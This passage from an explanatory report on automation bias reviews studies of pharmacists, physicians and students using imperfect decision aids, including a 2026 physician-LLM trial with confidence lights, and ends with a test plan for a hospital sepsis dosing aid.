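Adding the chart would catch about four more misfilled bottles and cause about 490 more unnecessary rejections, or more than 110 for each extra error caught. This could still be worthwhile if a rejection means a one-minute second look and a missed error could put a patient in hospital. But at a busy counter, hundreds of needless checks could distract pharmacists from other work.

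The difference between the displays may be partly due to differences between the people who used them. Each group had only 15 pharmacists, and those who saw only verdicts were about seven years older on average. Lester and colleagues combined the unaided results of both groups, so readers cannot tell from the published figures whether the pharmacists who saw the chart were already more cautious without it.

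*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a more recent trial that combined a general warning with a signal for each case. In the trial, 72 physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light beside each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

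According to the trial's registration, the researchers planned to set the light by having three AI models each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but less than 100%, and green only at 100%. The usual accuracy gives physicians a starting expectation, and the light signals when to depart from it. Because the same physicians saw both, the trial cannot show which one helped.

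The average gain could also include a loss on the cases where the chatbot's advice was good. A rise of 7.6 points over all six cases might mean a rise of about 15 points on the three flawed cases and no change on the others. It might equally mean a rise of 20 points on the flawed cases and a fall of 5 on the others, if the lights made physicians doubt good advice. With a chatbot that is wrong in only 10% of cases, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 1.5 points, and the second would lower it by 2.5.

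The lights may also work better for planted errors than for natural ones. AI raters can probably recognise a mistake that researchers have inserted into a good answer, but they may be less likely to recognise one they would have made themselves, and one of the three planned raters was GPT-5.1, the model that produced the recommendations. The trial also does not show whether hurried physicians would benefit, because the planned session of about 75 minutes allowed more than 12 minutes per case. Still, it is the best evidence so far that a confidence signal can help professionals who receive flawed advice, and a hospital could add one without retraining its staff.

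### Letting operators see the aid fail

Manzey and colleagues warned all their students that the aid was imperfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. In the first experiment, 43% of aided students still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Their second experiment tested whether seeing a failure works better than hearing about it.

All 88 students in this experiment used the version of the aid that carried out repairs once they approved them. For half of them, its first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before making a final error. Of the 44 students who had seen the early failure, 2 accepted the last wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

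The early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. Among students who worked through all 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the failure checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and then largely recovered, but their checking did not decline. A trainer would want this combination, since operators who distrust a good aid may stop using it.

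Trainers can put failures into simulated cases rather than make the real aid less reliable, since four correct diagnoses out of five would be a poor record in an emergency. Afterwards, they can tell trainees which advice was wrong and show them the evidence that would have revealed it. The main drawback is the training time this takes. Trainers should also include plenty of correct advice, or trainees may learn to reject everything.

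The evidence covers only a few hours with one simulated system. It does not show whether an early failure would still affect checking after six months of good advice, or whether operators with 12 seconds to decide could use what they had learned. Repeating the exercise periodically would be a sensible precaution, much as pilots practise engine failures that most will never experience.

### Selecting operators, tailoring aids or building one aid

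An organisation could respond to differences between people by selecting operators whose temperament suits the aid, giving different operators different versions, or building one aid that works for most of them. The first two options require the organisation to predict how each person will perform.

Personality questionnaires predict performance under pressure poorly. If trait scores and performance both followed a normal curve, the correlations in Brady and colleagues' review would mean that an employer who picked the less neurotic of two random candidates would get the better performer about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Picking the more conscientious candidate would work about 58% of the time, and picking the one with better working memory about 64%.

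Even these modest predictions concern how well people perform with an aid, not how much it helps them. Selecting operators by temperament also raises fairness problems. Candidates can guess which answers an employer wants, and a rule against hiring anxious people could exclude those with an anxiety disorder, whom disability law protects in many countries. An employer would need strong evidence to justify such a rule. A realistic trial with the aid would be fairer, because candidates would be doing the job.

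Tailoring avoids excluding anyone, but it helps only if different people do best with different versions. Suppose operators are on average 2 points more accurate with display A than with display B, and this difference has a standard deviation of 4 points across people. About 31% of people would then do better with B. If the organisation knew who they were, giving them B would raise average accuracy by 0.8 points compared with giving everyone A.

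If the questionnaire's correlation with the difference in accuracy between the two displays were only 0.2, the best rule would give display B to fewer than 1% of people and raise average accuracy by less than 0.01 points. Even if the displays were equally good on average, using the questionnaire to assign them would add only about 0.3 points. The organisation would also have to test, update and teach two versions, and an operator who took over a colleague's workstation in an emergency might find an unfamiliar display.

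Letting operators adjust the aid themselves may not improve their accuracy. Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose whether to use the fuller display for each mission, and the students were no more accurate than when the researchers chose for them. Students chose the fuller display 39% of the time in the first experiment and 43% in the second. In the second experiment, 24% never chose it and 14% always did.

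Students selected the fuller display more often for missions they considered difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. They may have been poor judges of when they needed help. The fuller display had only a small effect on accuracy in these experiments, so even perfect choices could not have helped much.

Another proposal is for the aid to adapt to the operator's state, for example by taking on more work when the operator becomes tired. Griffiths and colleagues asked students to rate their fatigue, workload and trust every three minutes. Students' odds of resolving a conflict the aid had missed were about 43% lower when they rated their workload one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, and about 29% lower when they rated their fatigue one point above average.

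These results suggest that adaptation could work, but the findings on trust that would guide it are not yet consistent. In a 2022 experiment by the same group, higher trust than usual predicted slower responses to the aid's failures. In 2025, higher trust did not predict speed, and students were more likely to resolve a missed conflict when their trust was above average. An aid based on the 2022 result would have treated rising trust as a danger sign and might have intervened at the wrong moments. A system that changes how much it does can also surprise the operator, who has to remember which tasks are currently theirs.

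Past behaviour is a better basis for tailoring than personality, as the alien-medicine experiment suggested. An organisation could measure how often people accept bad advice during training, when it knows which advice is wrong, and offer extra practice to those who often accept it. It would not need to build a second version of the aid or judge anyone's character.

For most organisations, one well-tested aid is the best starting point. Its designers should still look at how individuals perform, because an aid that improves average performance can harm a few people. Building a second version makes sense only if a trial shows that some identifiable group does better with it and that the gain justifies the extra testing and training.

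### A test plan for a new aid

Suppose a hospital wants to test an aid that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. The hospital needs to measure, on the same set of cases, how well doctors do alone, how well the aid does alone and how well doctors do with the aid. Comparing doctors with and without the aid shows whether it helps. Comparing doctors who have the aid with the aid alone shows whether they improve on its advice or lose accuracy by overriding it.

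Some doctors should see each case with the aid and others without it, and the order of cases should vary between doctors. In the pharmacist trial, the unaided and aided bottles were different, and everyone saw the bottles within each set in the same order, so differences in difficulty may have influenced the results. A panel of specialists should agree beforehand which doses are acceptable and which are dangerous.

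The test must include enough wrong advice to measure how doctors respond to it. Some errors should come from the aid's own past mistakes, and the hospital can plant others in easier cases. The hospital should score responses to right and wrong advice separately, then weight the two scores by the aid's actual reliability, as in the calculation for 10,000 bottles.

This weighting assumes that doctors respond to wrong advice the same way whether it is common or rare, which may not be true, since people who see many errors become more careful. One group of doctors should therefore see frequent errors, and another should see a long run of good advice followed by a single error, as in Manzey and colleagues' experiments. If the second group accepts the error much more often, the first group's results will make the aid look safer than it is.

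Comparing two versions of the aid takes more people than most experiments in this field have had. Suppose doctors accept 20% of dangerous advice with one version and 10% with the other. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 200 independent decisions on dangerous advice for each version. But decisions by the same doctor are correlated, so more are needed. If each doctor sees eight dangerous recommendations and the correlation is 0.2, each version needs about 60 doctors. A hospital that cannot recruit that many could run the test jointly with other hospitals.

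The hospital should test a dosing aid with the doctors who will use it, including junior staff and people who work nights. Time limits in the test should come from records of real shifts. A queue of patients with interruptions would be more realistic than a countdown for every case. The hospital should compare sessions held at the beginning and end of a shift. It should also record how long each decision takes, since an aid that improves doses but delays treatment may not help patients.

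Near the end, the researchers should switch the aid off without warning and see how well doctors manage. Any loss of skill after a few hours is likely to be smaller than the loss after years of use, so the hospital should repeat this test once doctors have used the aid for some time.

The hospital should write down its criteria for success before it sees any results. It might require that doctors with the aid choose acceptable doses more often than doctors without it, choose dangerous doses no more often, and take at most 30 seconds longer to decide. If doctors with the aid do worse than the aid alone, the hospital should examine the cases where they overrode it before deciding whether to change the display, the training or the division of work.

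Once the aid is in use, the hospital should record every recommendation and what the doctor did with it, including in cases that ended well. A software update can change how many errors the aid makes and how easy they are to spot, so each major update should go through a shorter version of the same test.
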